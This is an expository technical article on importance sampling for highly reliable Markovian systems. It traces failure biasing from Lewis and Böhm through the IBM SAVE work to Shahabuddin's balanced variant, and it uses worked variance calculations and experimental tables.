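# Failure biasing and balanced failure biasing: estimating rare failures of highly reliable Markovian systems

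## Redundant systems as Markov chains, and why direct simulation fails

Failure biasing is a simulation method for estimating how likely a highly reliable system is to fail. It applies to systems with redundancy, such as a database with duplicate processors and spare disks. Parts occasionally break and technicians replace them, and the system fails only when several parts are broken at once. A simulation that uses the true failure rates almost never reaches that point. Failure biasing makes part failures more frequent in the simulation and gives every run a weight that corrects for the change. Balanced failure biasing also gives every kind of part failure an equal share of the increase. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, trace the idea to Lewis and Böhm in 1984. They credit Perwez Shahabuddin with proving ten years later that the balanced variant keeps its accuracy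 however rare system failure becomes, for systems that meet certain conditions.

### Components, failures and repairs

Most of the theory uses a model that Shahabuddin set up in 1991 and that Nakayama restates in full in *Asymptotics of Likelihood Ratio Derivative Estimators*. A system has finitely many components, sorted into types. Components of type i have exponentially distributed lifetimes with failure rate λᵢ, so a working component fails within the next short interval dt with probability λᵢdt, regardless of its age. Repair times are also exponential. The system is therefore a Markov chain, because its future depends only on its present state. The state consists of which components are down and, where it matters, the order in which they wait for repair.

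One failure may bring others with it. When a component of type i fails in state x, the system jumps to state y with some probability pᵢ(x, y), and in y further components may be down too. Nakayama's example of such failure propagation is a processor whose failure contaminates a database. If nᵢ(x) components of type i are working in state x, the rate of the failure transition from x to y is

$$\text{rate}(x,y)=\sum_i n_i(x)\,\lambda_i\,p_i(x,y).$$

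Repair transitions have their own rates, which may depend on the state in almost any way. There may be one technician or ten, some parts may take priority over others, and replacing a module may restore several components at once. The model does not allow one component to fail and another to return to service in the same step, as when a technician breaks one part while replacing another. *Techniques for Fast Simulation of Models of Highly Dependable Systems* (Nicola, Shahabuddin and Nakayama, 2001) describes richer versions of the model with spare components and dormant ones, such as a processor whose power supply is down. Most of the results carry over to these versions.

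The modeller then classifies each state as operational or failed. Putting more components in working order must never turn an operational system into a failed one, so the system can enter a failed state only through a failure transition.

### Too many states to solve

In principle, one can compute the probability of failure from each state without simulation, by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. The obstacle is the number of states, which is 2ᴷ for K distinguishable components that are each working or failed. Forty components give about 10¹² states. Treating components of the same type as interchangeable reduces this number. Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann, in *Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*, count (n₁+1)(n₂+1)···(n_c+1) states for c types with n₁ to n_c components, but this still grows exponentially with the number of types.

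The repair rule can affect the number of states as much as the number of parts does. Reijsbergen and colleagues studied a standard benchmark, a distributed database with two processors, two pairs of disk controllers and six clusters of disks. Their model had 421,875 states when it recorded only how many parts of each type were down. When they changed to a single repair unit that serves parts in the order they failed, the state had to record that order too. Since k parts can fail in k! different orders, the model of the same hardware grew to 2,123,047,371 states.

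Size is the main difficulty, but Nicola and colleagues point out that failure and repair rates of very different magnitudes also make the equations hard to solve numerically, even when the model is of moderate size. Analysts can extend the range of numerical solution a good deal by merging equivalent states, or by cutting off unlikely ones and bounding the error. When the chain fits in memory, numerical solution is usually the better tool. On the database benchmark, the model checker PRISM typically found the answer within a second, faster than the simulation method that Reijsbergen and colleagues were proposing. The case for simulation rests on models that do not fit, because a simulation program stores only the current state and the rules for leaving it, not the whole list of states.

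### Cycles and the probability γ

Let state 0 be the state in which every component works. The system starts in state 0 and, because the chain has no memory, starts afresh each time it returns there. A cycle is a run from state 0 until the next return to state 0. The quantity to estimate is γ, the probability that the system fails before it returns to state 0. Several more familiar measures depend on γ, and it is the part of them that is hard to estimate. For example, *A Unified Framework for Simulating Markovian Models of Highly Dependable Systems* (Goyal, Shahabuddin and colleagues, 1989) shows that the mean time to failure is a ratio with γ as its denominator.

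Whether the system fails within a cycle depends on the sequence of states and not on the time it spends in each. The simulation can therefore drop the clock and keep only the jumps. From state x the chain moves to state y with probability

$$P(x,y)=\frac{\text{rate}(x,y)}{\text{total rate out of }x}.$$

This is the embedded discrete chain, and everything below concerns it. A path is a sequence of states, and its probability P(path) is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A failure path starts in state 0 and reaches a failed state without returning to 0 in between. The quantity γ is the sum of P(path) over all failure paths.

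The model assumes that failures are rare relative to repairs. Each failure rate has the form λᵢ = cᵢε^bᵢ, where ε is a small number called the rarity parameter, cᵢ is a constant, and bᵢ is at least 1. Repair rates do not depend on ε. Researchers then study the model's behavior as ε goes to 0. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to εᵏ has order k.

A real system has fixed rates and no ε. Suppose a disk lasts 10,000 hours on average and takes an hour to replace. Its failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, which a modeller may write as ε with ε = 10⁻⁴ or as ε² with ε = 10⁻². The choice doesn't affect the simulation, but it changes the limit as ε goes to 0, and therefore which theorems apply. In the database study, Reijsbergen and colleagues made disk repairs slower than other repairs by a factor of ε, which they note was their own addition to the benchmark.

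The other assumption is that every state except 0 has a repair transition, so repair is under way whenever any component is down. Some repair therefore always proceeds at a rate that does not shrink, and every failure transition from these states has a probability of order 1 or higher. In state 0 nothing needs repair, so the next transition must be a failure, and the most frequent kind of failure has a probability of order 0. Systems that postpone repairs violate the assumption, and *Fast Simulation of Markov Chains with Small Transition Probabilities* gives examples of such systems in which the variance of the older schemes becomes infinite.

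Nakayama adds two milder conditions. First, every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes deadlocks such as two failed parts, neither of which can be repaired before the other. Second, any direct jump from state 0 to a failed state must be much rarer than the most common failure, since otherwise system failure would not be rare. Shahabuddin proved that under these conditions γ behaves like a₀εʳ for some constant a₀ > 0 and integer r ≥ 1.

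### An example with seven components

The example in this and later sections is a small system with two A units, each with failure rate ε², and n = 5 B units, each with failure rate ε. Each failed unit is repaired at rate 1, independently of the others. The system fails when both A units or all five B units are down. It has only 3 × 6 = 18 states, so we can check any simulation of it against the exact answer.

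On the path A, A, one A unit fails and then the other. In state 0 the A units fail at total rate 2ε² and the B units at total rate 5ε, so the first step is an A failure with probability 2ε²/(5ε + 2ε²), roughly 0.4ε. The remaining A unit fails at rate ε² and the repair rate is 1, so the second step has probability about ε². The whole path therefore has probability 0.4ε³ to leading order.

In a sequence of five B failures in a row, the first step has probability close to 1. With k of the B units down, 5 − k can still fail while k repairs are in progress, so the remaining four steps have probabilities of about 4ε, 3ε/2, 2ε/3 and ε/4. The product of these four approximations is exactly ε⁴.

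All other failure paths, such as one on which a B unit fails while an A unit is under repair, have order 4 or higher, so γ is 0.4ε³ to leading order and r = 3. At ε = 0.01, the leading term is about 4·10⁻⁷, and the higher-order terms add about 7 percent. A single A unit is then a hundred times more reliable than a single B unit, but the pair of A units causes nearly all system failures because there are only two of them.

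The number of steps on a path is a poor guide to its probability. In an example from Nakayama, a system has two components of each of two types, all failing at rate ε, and one component of a third type, which fails at rate ε³ and whose failure alone brings the system down. The one-step path, in which that single component fails, has probability ε²/4. The two-step paths, in which both components of a pair fail, each have probability ε/2 and together account for nearly all of γ.

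### What direct simulation costs

Direct simulation runs N cycles with the original probabilities P and reports the fraction that end in failure. Each cycle is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability γ, so one cycle has variance γ(1 − γ) and the average of N cycles has variance γ(1 − γ)/N. The useful yardstick is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimator divided by the quantity estimated:

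$$\text{relative error}=\frac{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/N}}{\gamma}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma N}}.$$

As γ goes to 0 with N fixed, the relative error grows without bound. Since γ behaves like a₀εʳ, the relative error grows like ε^(−r/2). In the example system r is 3, so dividing ε by ten multiplies the relative error by about 32, and restoring the old precision takes a thousand times as many cycles.

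A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations to either side. For an interval of ±10%, the relative error must therefore be 0.1/1.96, or 5.1%, which makes N roughly 384/γ. Since a system failure occurs once every 1/γ cycles on average, the simulation must produce about 384 system failures whatever γ is. For the example system at ε = 0.01, that takes about 10⁹ cycles. Nearly all of them end without a system failure, and about 96 in every 100 consist only of one unit failing and being repaired. Nakayama notes that the mean cycle length stays bounded as ε shrinks, so the growth in computing time comes entirely from the number of cycles.

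Stopping the simulation early can give a misleading estimate with no sign of a problem in the output. With a million cycles on the example system, the chance of observing no failures is about two in three. The estimate and its estimated variance are then both 0. If exactly one failure occurs, the estimate is 10⁻⁶, more than twice the true value.

Reijsbergen and colleagues ran into this with a system of two component types and four units of each. At ε = 0.1, where γ is about 10⁻³, direct simulation gave a 95% interval of ±6%. At ε = 0.01, where γ is about 10⁻⁶, it gave no estimate. (They state a sample of 10,000 runs, though an interval of ±6% at a probability of 10⁻³ takes about a million. A blank at 10⁻⁶ is unsurprising with either number.)

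### Importance sampling

The remedy is to simulate a different chain. Importance sampling replaces the probabilities P(x, y) by other probabilities Q(x, y), under which failure paths are more common, and counts each failure path with a weight instead of counting it as 1. The weight is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the path under P divided by its probability under Q. Because both probabilities are products over the steps, so is the ratio. For a path through the states x₀, x₁, …, x_m,

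$$L(\text{path})=\frac{P(\text{path})}{Q(\text{path})}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{P(x_{j-1},x_j)}{Q(x_{j-1},x_j)}.$$

The program starts each cycle with a weight of 1 and multiplies it by one factor per step. It records the final weight if the cycle ends in system failure, or 0 if the chain returns to state 0 first. The estimate of γ is the average of the recorded values over N cycles.

This average is unbiased, meaning its expected value is γ. Each failure path is sampled with probability Q(path) and then contributes P(path)/Q(path), so its expected contribution is P(path), and these contributions sum to γ over all failure paths. The only condition on Q is that it must give positive probability to every failure path that is possible under P. Otherwise the estimate omits part of γ. Goyal and colleagues stress that the simulated process need not be a Markov chain, so the probabilities at a given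 step may depend on what has already happened in the cycle.

Unbiasedness, then, comes almost free, and everything turns on the variance. The same bookkeeping gives the second moment, the expected value of the squared record. Each failure path contributes its squared weight times its probability under Q:

$$E_Q\big[(\text{record})^2\big]=\sum_{\text{failure paths}}Q(\text{path})\left(\frac{P(\text{path})}{Q(\text{path})}\right)^{2}=\sum_{\text{failure paths}}\frac{P(\text{path})^2}{Q(\text{path})}.$$

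The variance of one record is this sum minus γ². In the direct simulation of the previous section, Q equals P and the sum is γ. Because a variance cannot be negative, the sum cannot fall below γ². A better choice of Q can therefore reduce the sum by at most a factor of 1/γ, which is more than two million for the example system at ε = 0.01.

Whether a given Q reduces the variance depends on its weights. One can also write each term of the sum as P(path) times L(path). Goyal and colleagues conclude that importance sampling has a smaller variance than direct simulation if the likelihood ratio is below 1 on every failure path. Failure paths that Q makes less likely than they were under P have weights above 1, possibly far above, and a single such path can dominate the sum. Making system failure more frequent overall therefore does not guarantee a better estimate.

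### Bounded relative error

An importance sampling scheme has bounded relative error if its relative error, for a fixed number of cycles, stays below some constant as ε goes to 0. Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, express this as a condition on the second moment, requiring that the sum of P(path)²/Q(path), divided by γ², stay bounded. Since γ has order r, the sum must have order 2r. The number of cycles that gives ±10% at one value of ε then gives the same precision, up to a constant factor, at every smaller ε.

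The definition does not account for computing time, and Blanchet and colleagues show how one could exploit that. If an estimator's second moment divided by γ² grows like 1/ε, redefining one "record" as the average of 1/ε independent records gives bounded relative error, but the computing time per record then grows without limit. They therefore also define versions of such properties that include expected computing time as a factor.

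Nicola and colleagues caution that the bound on relative error applies in the limit and may be large, so a scheme with bounded relative error can still need a great many cycles. For highly redundant systems with realistic failure rates, such a scheme may not even outperform direct simulation.

In the example system, γ² is (0.4ε³)² = 0.16ε⁶ to leading order, and the path A, A contributes γ²/Q(A, A) to the second moment. Suppose that Q gives this path a probability of 0.1 and that the other paths add little. The second moment is then about 10γ², and an interval of ±10% takes about 3,500 cycles at ε = 0.01, instead of 10⁹, and the same number at every smaller ε. If the probability of A, A under Q shrinks with ε, however slowly, the relative error grows without bound. The path of five B failures contributes ε⁸ divided by its probability under Q, so that probability can shrink as fast as ε² without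 the term outgrowing γ².

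## 1984 to 1989: failure biasing is introduced and built into a reliability tool

E. E. Lewis and Franz Böhm of Northwestern University introduced failure biasing in 1984, in *Monte Carlo Simulation of Markov Unreliability Models*. They wanted to estimate the probability that a system fails during a mission of fixed length. Lewis recalls in *Monte Carlo Reliability Analysis* (1989) that the usual simulation drew a failure time for every component in every run, although components rarely failed during the mission. Lewis and his students instead followed the Markov chain from one transition to the next, so each run needed only one or a few random draws and little computing time. However, a highly reliable system could still take many millions of runs.

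They used failure biasing to reduce the number of runs needed. It is a form of importance sampling, which physicists already used in neutron transport calculations. A second technique, forced transitions, made the next component failure occur before the end of the mission. Lewis estimates that the two together improved efficiency by a factor of well over a thousand. Lewis and Tu (1985), in *Monte Carlo Simulation of Reliability Problems*, give an example with ten components and a mission of 1,000 hours. They estimated a failure probability of 4.4·10⁻⁵ from 10,000 runs, with a standard error of 5·10⁻⁷, about 1 percent of the estimate. Direct simulation would need roughly 180 million runs for the same standard error.

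### Simple failure biasing

Failure biasing changes only which transition comes next, not when it comes, so it works for γ as well as for missions of fixed length. The version that Lewis and Tu describe is now called simple failure biasing. Let f(x) be the total original probability of the failure transitions in state x. The biasing parameter ρ replaces this total, and the transitions of each kind keep their proportions to one another:

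$$Q(x,y)=\begin{cases}\rho\,\dfrac{P(x,y)}{f(x)} & \text{if } x\to y \text{ is a failure,}\\[2ex](1-\rho)\,\dfrac{P(x,y)}{1-f(x)} & \text{if } x\to y \text{ is a repair.}\end{cases}$$

The program starts each cycle and records its result as in any importance sampling scheme. The rule for each step depends on the state.

- In state 0, and in any other state with only one kind of transition, draw the next state with the original probabilities and leave the weight alone.
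- In a state with both kinds, choose a failure with probability ρ and a repair otherwise, and draw the particular transition in the original proportions. Multiply the weight by f(x)/ρ after a failure, or by (1 − f(x))/(1 − ρ) after a repair.

In the example system at ε = 0.01 with two B units down, the three working B units and the two A units fail at a total rate of 0.0302 and repairs occur at a total rate of 2, so f is about 0.015. With ρ = 0.5, the next transition is a failure half the time instead of once in 67. A failure multiplies the weight by 0.03 and a repair multiplies it by 1.97. The A units still account for fewer than 1 in 100 of the failures. Keeping the failures in their original proportions does little harm here, but it is a serious weakness in unbalanced systems.

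To estimate γ, the simulation can stop the cycle at the system failure. Other measures depend on what happens afterwards, such as how long the system stays down, so Lewis and Tu continued the run but switched the biasing off after the first system failure. If the biasing stayed on, the simulation would produce very long runs with many system failures and negligible weights.

### Choosing ρ

More cycles reach system failure when ρ is larger. In the example system, the path of five B failures in a row includes four biased steps, so a cycle follows it with probability about ρ⁴, which is 6 percent at ρ = 0.5 and 66 percent at ρ = 0.9.

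The drawback of a large ρ is that each repair multiplies the weight by about 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 at ρ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.999. Failure paths that include repairs then become rare in the simulation and have large weights when they do occur.

To see how bad this can get, consider a detour in which another component fails and then returns to service, leaving the chain where it was. The detour has probability about f under P and ρ(1 − ρ) under Q. Adding it to a failure path multiplies that path's term in the second moment, P(path)²/Q(path), by

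$$\frac{f^2}{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

With f = 0.02 and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 0.0016, so paths with detours contribute little. Once 1 − ρ falls below about f², here 0.0004, the factor exceeds 1. Each extra detour then increases a path's contribution, and the sum diverges. The estimator is still unbiased, but its variance is infinite however many cycles are simulated. Lewis and Tu recommended a ρ of at least 0.5 and used 0.9 in their examples.

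### Mean time to failure as a ratio

A group at IBM's Watson Research Center, including Ambuj Goyal, Philip Heidelberger, Victor Nicola and Perwez Shahabuddin, applied the method to computer systems. Peter Glynn of Stanford worked with them. The group was interested in measures that are not tied to a fixed mission, including the mean time to failure.

*Variance reduction in mean time to failure simulations* (Shahabuddin, Nicola and colleagues, 1988) explains why biasing whole runs, from the start until the system fails, does not work for estimating the mean time to failure. Biasing makes the typical run end too early and gives it a weight below 1, so its weighted failure time is too small. Since the average of the weighted times is unbiased, a few runs with very large weighted times must make up the difference, which increases the variance.

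Their solution was to break the run into cycles. Let T_F be the time of the first system failure and T₀ the time of the first return to state 0. With probability γ the system fails first, and the run is over at T_F. Otherwise the chain is back in state 0 at T₀ and starts afresh, with an expected time E[T_F] still to go. Therefore

$$E[T_F]=E[\min(T_F,T_0)]+(1-\gamma)\,E[T_F],$$

and solving for E[T_F] gives

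$$E[T_F]=\frac{E[\min(T_F,T_0)]}{\gamma}.$$

The numerator is the mean length of a cycle that stops early if the system fails. It is easy to estimate because nearly every cycle ends without a system failure. Only the denominator γ is hard to estimate. Shahabuddin and colleagues point out that under direct simulation the ratio has the same asymptotic variance as the plain average of failure times, so the formula alone gains nothing. The formula helps because it isolates γ, a rare-event probability to which one can apply failure biasing.

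To estimate the numerator, the program adds up the mean holding times of the states it visits instead of drawing random times. The mean holding time of a state is 1 divided by the total rate out of it. Goyal and colleagues cite a proof that using mean holding times always reduces the variance.

### Separate runs for numerator and denominator

The simplest program uses the same biased cycles to estimate both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Adrian Conway and Goyal did this in 1987 for steady-state availability, the long-run fraction of time that a system is up. According to Shahabuddin and colleagues, Conway and Goyal reduced the variance by four orders of magnitude on a model with 70 components, whose Markov chain has 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) states.

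But biasing makes the numerator harder to estimate. In the usual cycle, one component fails and a technician repairs it. This cycle has probability close to 1 under P but only 1 − ρ under Q, so it carries a weight of about 1/(1 − ρ) when sampled under Q. The variance of the weighted record divided by its squared mean is roughly ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 9 at ρ = 0.9 and 999 at ρ = 0.999. Without biasing, this ratio would be close to 0, as long as the mean holding times replace the random ones.

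Goyal, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin therefore proposed in 1987 to estimate the two parts from independent runs, using failure biasing for the rare part and direct simulation for the other. They called this measure-specific dynamic importance sampling. "Dynamic" means that the sampling can change during a cycle, for example by switching the biasing off after a system failure.

The program must then divide its computing time between the two runs. If the runs are independent, the squared relative error of the ratio is approximately the sum of the squared relative errors of its two parts. This sum is smallest when each part gets time in proportion to its relative standard deviation per cycle multiplied by the square root of its computing time per cycle. In these models, the formula assigns almost all the time to the rare-event part. The group still reserved at least 10 percent for direct simulation,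 because the estimate of its variance became unstable with fewer cycles.

### The 1988 experiment

Shahabuddin and colleagues tested this on a system with ten types of component and two units of each. Every unit fails at rate λ, a single technician picks failed units at random and repairs them at rate 1, and the system fails when both units of any type are down. In nearly all system failures, one unit fails and its partner fails before the repair is finished. The partner does so with probability about λ, so γ is about λ. The first unit failure takes 1/(20λ) on average, so the mean time to system failure is about 1/(20λ²).

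Simple failure biasing is not ideal even for this symmetric system. After the first failure, the partner is only one of 19 working units, so it fails next with probability only ρ/19. The group therefore added a second parameter, here called σ, which is the share of the failure probability assigned to the types with the most units already down. With this change, the partner fails next with probability ρσ. A cycle on this path has weight λ/(ρσ), and the variance of one record, divided by γ², is about 1/(ρσ) − 1. At ρ = σ = 0.9 this is 0.23, compared with about 20 for simple failure biasing at the same ρ.

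For λ = 10⁻⁵ the exact mean time to failure is about 5·10⁸. Each experiment simulated 4,000,000 transitions. Direct simulation gave a 99% confidence interval of about ±62 percent of the exact value. The intervals with biasing were much narrower:

| ρ and σ | Same biased cycles for both parts | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.60% | ±0.42% |
| 0.9 | ±0.88% | ±0.13% |
| 0.99 | ±2.6% | ±0.036% |
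| 0.999 | ±8.2% | ±0.008% |

Both columns follow the formulas above. With shared cycles, the error grows with ρ because the estimate of the numerator becomes less accurate. The error shrinks as ρ grows when the runs are separate, because almost every biased cycle takes the main path and has nearly the same weight.

Raising the parameters reduces the variance only up to a point. At λ = 10⁻³, where the mean time to failure is 49,257, direct simulation gave an interval of ±2,714. Separate runs with both parameters at 0.9 gave ±51, a variance about 2,800 times smaller, but at 0.99 the interval widened to ±243. Shahabuddin and colleagues report that the variance rises for very large parameter values, and that the variance estimate took longest to settle there.

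The detour calculation suggests that the situation was worse than that. The detour here is a failure in another type, followed by the repair of either failed unit. It has probability 18λ = 0.018 under P and ρ(1 − σ)(1 − ρ) under Q. With both parameters at 0.9, it multiplies a path's term in the second moment by 0.036. With both at 0.99, the factor is about 3.3, so the true variance is infinite and the reported ±243 does not measure the error. This is easy to miss because a run of finite length always gives a finite variance estimate.

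The same paper tried a hybrid of simulation and numerical solution. The hybrid solves numerically for the chain's behavior while fewer than k components are down and simulates only once k are down. With k = 2, this reduced the variance about 28-fold at λ = 10⁻³, far less than failure biasing did. The hybrid also needs calculations in advance and works only for the mean time to failure, so the group continued with importance sampling.

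### Steady-state unavailability

Steady-state unavailability, the long-run fraction of time that the system is down, is also a ratio over cycles:

$$U=\frac{E[\text{time down during a cycle}]}{E[\text{length of a cycle}]}.$$

This time the numerator depends on rare events, because downtime is 0 in nearly every cycle. The group therefore used failure biasing to estimate the numerator and ordinary simulation to estimate the denominator. Each cycle must now continue until the system returns to state 0, even if the system fails on the way.

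Goyal and colleagues used a small model to work out what the biasing should do after a system failure. The model has two identical components, and the system is down when both have failed. When one component is down, the other fails before the first is repaired with a small probability δ. Otherwise the chain returns to state 0, where both components work. The number of visits to the failed state in a cycle is therefore i with probability (1 − δ)δⁱ, and the expected time down in a cycle with i visits is proportional to i.

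For a model this small, we can write down the ideal change of probabilities, under which every cycle records the same value and the variance is 0. It samples each cycle in proportion to its original probability times its time down, so i visits have probability i(1 − δ)²δⁱ⁻¹. Cycles with no visit never occur, so the chain first goes from one failed component to system failure with probability 1. After that first visit, it returns from one failed component to state 0 with probability (1 − δ)², close to the original 1 − δ. The ideal scheme thus changes the probabilities greatly until the system fails and only slightly afterwards, much as Lewis and Tu did when they switched the biasing off. For the length of a cycle, the ideal probabilities are close to the original ones, which supports estimating that length by direct simulation.

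The ideal probabilities for larger models depend on the quantity being estimated, so the group applied the same pattern to them as a heuristic. The same biased cycles can provide estimates of both the unavailability and γ, and in these systems the two estimates are nearly proportional.

### The SAVE package and the 1989 experiments

The group built these methods into SAVE, the System Availability Estimator, so that designers could use them without knowing anything about importance sampling. *Modeling and analysis of system dependability using the System Availability Estimator* (Goyal, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1994) explains that the user lists the components, how they fail and are repaired, how they depend on one another, and when the system counts as available. SAVE turns this description into a Markov chain. It can solve small models numerically and simulate larger ones with importance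 sampling. A single simulation run can estimate all the measures because the program keeps a separate running total for each.

In the 1989 experiments, Goyal and colleagues simulated a computer system with two types of processor, two sets of controllers and six clusters of four disks. In the balanced version, each processor and controller set had two units, and any set or cluster could lose one unit without causing a system failure. Processors and controllers failed on average once every 2,000 hours, and disks once every 6,000. For the unbalanced version, the group doubled the number of processors of each type to four, doubled the failure rate of each processor, and made everything else ten times more reliable. Processor failures were then by far the most common, but they seldom caused a system failure.

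The group compared simple failure biasing with two other ways of dividing ρ among the failure transitions. One gave each transition an equal share, which is the idea behind balanced failure biasing. The other gave priority to component types that already had a failed unit, much like the rule of 1988. The table shows the half-widths of 90% confidence intervals relative to the estimates. The estimates are of unavailability for the balanced system, after about 100,000 transitions, and of mean time to failure for the unbalanced system, after about 1,000,000.

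| Method | Balanced system | Unbalanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | ±27.1% | ±164.5% |
| Simple failure biasing | ±7.6% | ±43.7% |
| Equal shares | ±6.2% | ±2.3% |
| Priority to types with a unit down | ±2.7% | ±5.1% |
| Best of these for each system, with separate runs | ±1.0% | ±2.0% |

Goyal and colleagues write that simple failure biasing reduced the variance by many orders of magnitude, but the half-widths in the table imply a factor of about 13 for the balanced system and 14 for the unbalanced one. The second figure is unreliable because a half-width of ±164.5 percent is exactly what a run with a single system failure gives. There was less to gain in the balanced system because failure was not especially rare (γ was about 8·10⁻⁴). The biasing rules differed most in the unbalanced system, where equal shares gave a variance about 360 times smaller than simple failure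 biasing did with the same number of transitions.

The group tested whether 90% intervals for the balanced system's unavailability contained the true value about 90% of the time, repeating runs of three different lengths 100 times each. With short direct runs, 46% of the intervals missed the true value, in every case because no system failure occurred during the run. Intervals from the biased runs contained it close to 90% of the time, except in the longest runs with separate sampling, which were also the most precise, where the figure was only 81%.

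Goyal and colleagues repeated the calculation at higher numerical precision and got essentially the same result. With a different random number generator and 200 repetitions, coverage rose to 85 percent, still significantly below 90. They never found the cause, but suspected that their biasing, which steers the system toward its most likely failures, was missing less likely ones that begin to matter at such high precision.

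They also doubted that anyone needs such a precise answer when the failure rates are uncertain. Lewis and Tu had tested the effect of this uncertainty in 1985 by drawing the rates for their ten-component example from distributions with an uncertainty factor of three. With 1,000 draws of the rates and only 25 runs for each, about three quarters of the uncertainty in the result came from the rates rather than the limited number of runs.

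## 1990 to 1994: balanced failure biasing and the proof of bounded relative error

On the unbalanced computer system of 1989, giving every failure transition an equal share had worked far better than simple failure biasing. Goyal and colleagues' intuitive explanation was that equal shares make a reliable component fail more often in the simulation, and if that component has little redundancy, its failures may lie on a likely path to system failure. In *Importance Sampling for the Simulation of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems*, Shahabuddin (1994) proved that simple failure biasing may not have bounded relative error for a large class of systems, and that a modified scheme, balanced failure biasing, has it in general. The work was known before publication, as Nakayama cites versions from 1990 and 1991.

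### How simple failure biasing misses the main path

Simple failure biasing rarely samples the main failure path of the example system with two A units and five B units. This path is A, A, with probability 0.4ε³. Simple failure biasing doesn't change the transition probabilities out of state 0, so an A unit fails first with probability 0.4ε, as in the original chain. In the next state, with one A unit down, the failure transitions together receive probability ρ = 0.5. But the B units fail at a total rate of 5ε and the remaining A unit at a rate of only ε², so the A unit gets about ε/5 of that probability, or 0.1ε. The simulation therefore takes the path A, A with probability 0.04ε². At ε = 0.01 this is 4·10⁻⁶, or one cycle in 250,000. About one cycle in 16 follows the path of five B failures in a row, which contributes little to γ.

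A simulation of 10,000 cycles has a 96 percent chance of missing A, A, and most runs of this size also miss its close variants, in which one or two B units fail along the way. The estimate from such a run is little more than the probability of losing all five B units, about 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval of roughly ±8 percent. The true γ is about 4.3·10⁻⁷, roughly forty times larger. The run looks reliable because about 2,000 of the 10,000 cycles end in a system failure. Under direct simulation, a run that is too short usually produces no failures at all, so the user can at least see that something is wrong.

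If the run does happen to include A, A once, the record for that cycle is 0.4ε³/0.04ε² = 10ε, or 0.1. The estimate then jumps to about 10⁻⁵, more than twenty times too high. These errors cancel on average, because the estimator is unbiased, but the variance is enormous. The path contributes

$$\frac{P(A,A)^2}{Q(A,A)}=\frac{(0.4\varepsilon^3)^2}{0.04\varepsilon^2}=4\varepsilon^4$$

to the second moment. Dividing by γ² gives 25/ε², which is 250,000 at ε = 0.01. An interval of ±10% takes about 96 million cycles. That is a tenth of what direct simulation needs, but the number grows a hundredfold each time ε shrinks by a factor of ten.

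### Balanced failure biasing

Balanced failure biasing removes the original failure probabilities from the choice among failures. Let m(x) be the number of different failure transitions out of state x, and let f(x) again be their total original probability. The new probabilities are

$$Q(x,y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{m(0)} & \text{if } x=0,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\rho}{m(x)} & \text{if } x\to y \text{ is a failure and } x \text{ also has repairs,}\\[2ex](1-\rho)\,\dfrac{P(x,y)}{1-f(x)} & \text{if } x\to y \text{ is a repair and } x \text{ also has failures,}\\[2ex]P(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has only repairs.}\end{cases}$$

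The only extra work in balanced failure biasing, compared with simple failure biasing, is counting the failure transitions. Nakayama recommends a ρ between 0.5 and 0.9, based on the IBM group's experiments.

In the example system, state 0 has two failure transitions, one for each type, so an A unit fails first with probability 1/2. The second A unit then fails with probability ρ/2 = 1/4, so the simulation now takes the path A, A with probability 1/8 at every value of ε. Each such cycle records 0.4ε³ × 8 = 3.2ε³, and the path contributes 8γ² to the second moment.

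The five-B path contributes 3,200ε² times γ², which is about a third of γ² at ε = 0.01 and vanishes as ε goes to 0. The variance of one record, divided by γ², therefore tends to 7, and about 2,700 cycles then give ±10%. With ρ = 0.9 the limit is 3.4 instead of 7, so the exact choice of ρ makes little difference here.

Balancing in state 0 is essential, even though failures are not rare there. If the program kept the original probabilities in state 0 and balanced only the later states, it would take A, A with probability 0.4ε × 1/4 = 0.1ε, and the relative error would still grow without bound. The table gives the computation required, to leading order, for the example system with ρ = 0.5.

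| Scheme | Probability of sampling A, A | Cycles for ±10% at ε = 0.01 | Cycles for ±10% at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 0.4ε³ | 960 million | 960 billion |
| Simple failure biasing | 0.04ε² | 96 million | 9.6 billion |
| Balanced, except in state 0 | 0.1ε | 380,000 | 3.8 million |
| Balanced failure biasing | 1/8 | 2,700 | 2,700 |

Reijsbergen and colleagues use a variant that also divides the probability 1 − ρ equally among the repair transitions, with ρ = 1/2. The variant changes the constants in the variance but not the orders, because the repair probabilities already do not shrink with ε.

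Balanced failure biasing gives each failure transition from a state the same probability, so the result depends on how the modeller defines the states. The calculation above treats units of the same type as interchangeable. If the model instead tracks each unit separately, state 0 has seven failure transitions and the next state has six. The simulation then samples the two A failures, in either order, with total probability 2/7 × 1/12 = 1/42, and the relative variance tends to 41. The relative error is still bounded, but the same precision requires about six times as many cycles.

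### What equal shares cost

Nicola and colleagues point out that balancing wastes some probability on paths that do not need it. It also takes probability away from paths that simple failure biasing samples well. In the example system, the probability of sampling five B failures in a row falls from about 1/16 to 1/512. This drop does no harm here because the A units cause most system failures. If the B units caused most of them, simple failure biasing would be better.

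Simple failure biasing can even win on an unbalanced system. Recall Nakayama's system with two pairs of components that fail at rate ε and a single component that fails at rate ε³ and brings the system down alone. With ρ = 0.5, the variance of one record divided by γ² tends to 5.25 under simple failure biasing and to 8 under balanced failure biasing. (Nakayama gives 9/ρ − 1 for the balanced scheme, which would be 17, but adding up P²/Q over the two main paths gives 9/(2ρ) − 1.)

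The result depends on how rare the single component's failure is. Simple failure biasing samples that one-step path with its original probability, so the path's probability and its contribution to the second moment are both ε²/4. Since γ is close to ε, this is about a quarter of γ². If the component failed at rate ε² instead, both would be ε/4. The contribution divided by γ² would then grow like 1/ε as ε shrinks, so simple failure biasing would no longer have bounded relative error. Balanced failure biasing gives the path probability 1/3 in both cases.

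### The theorems

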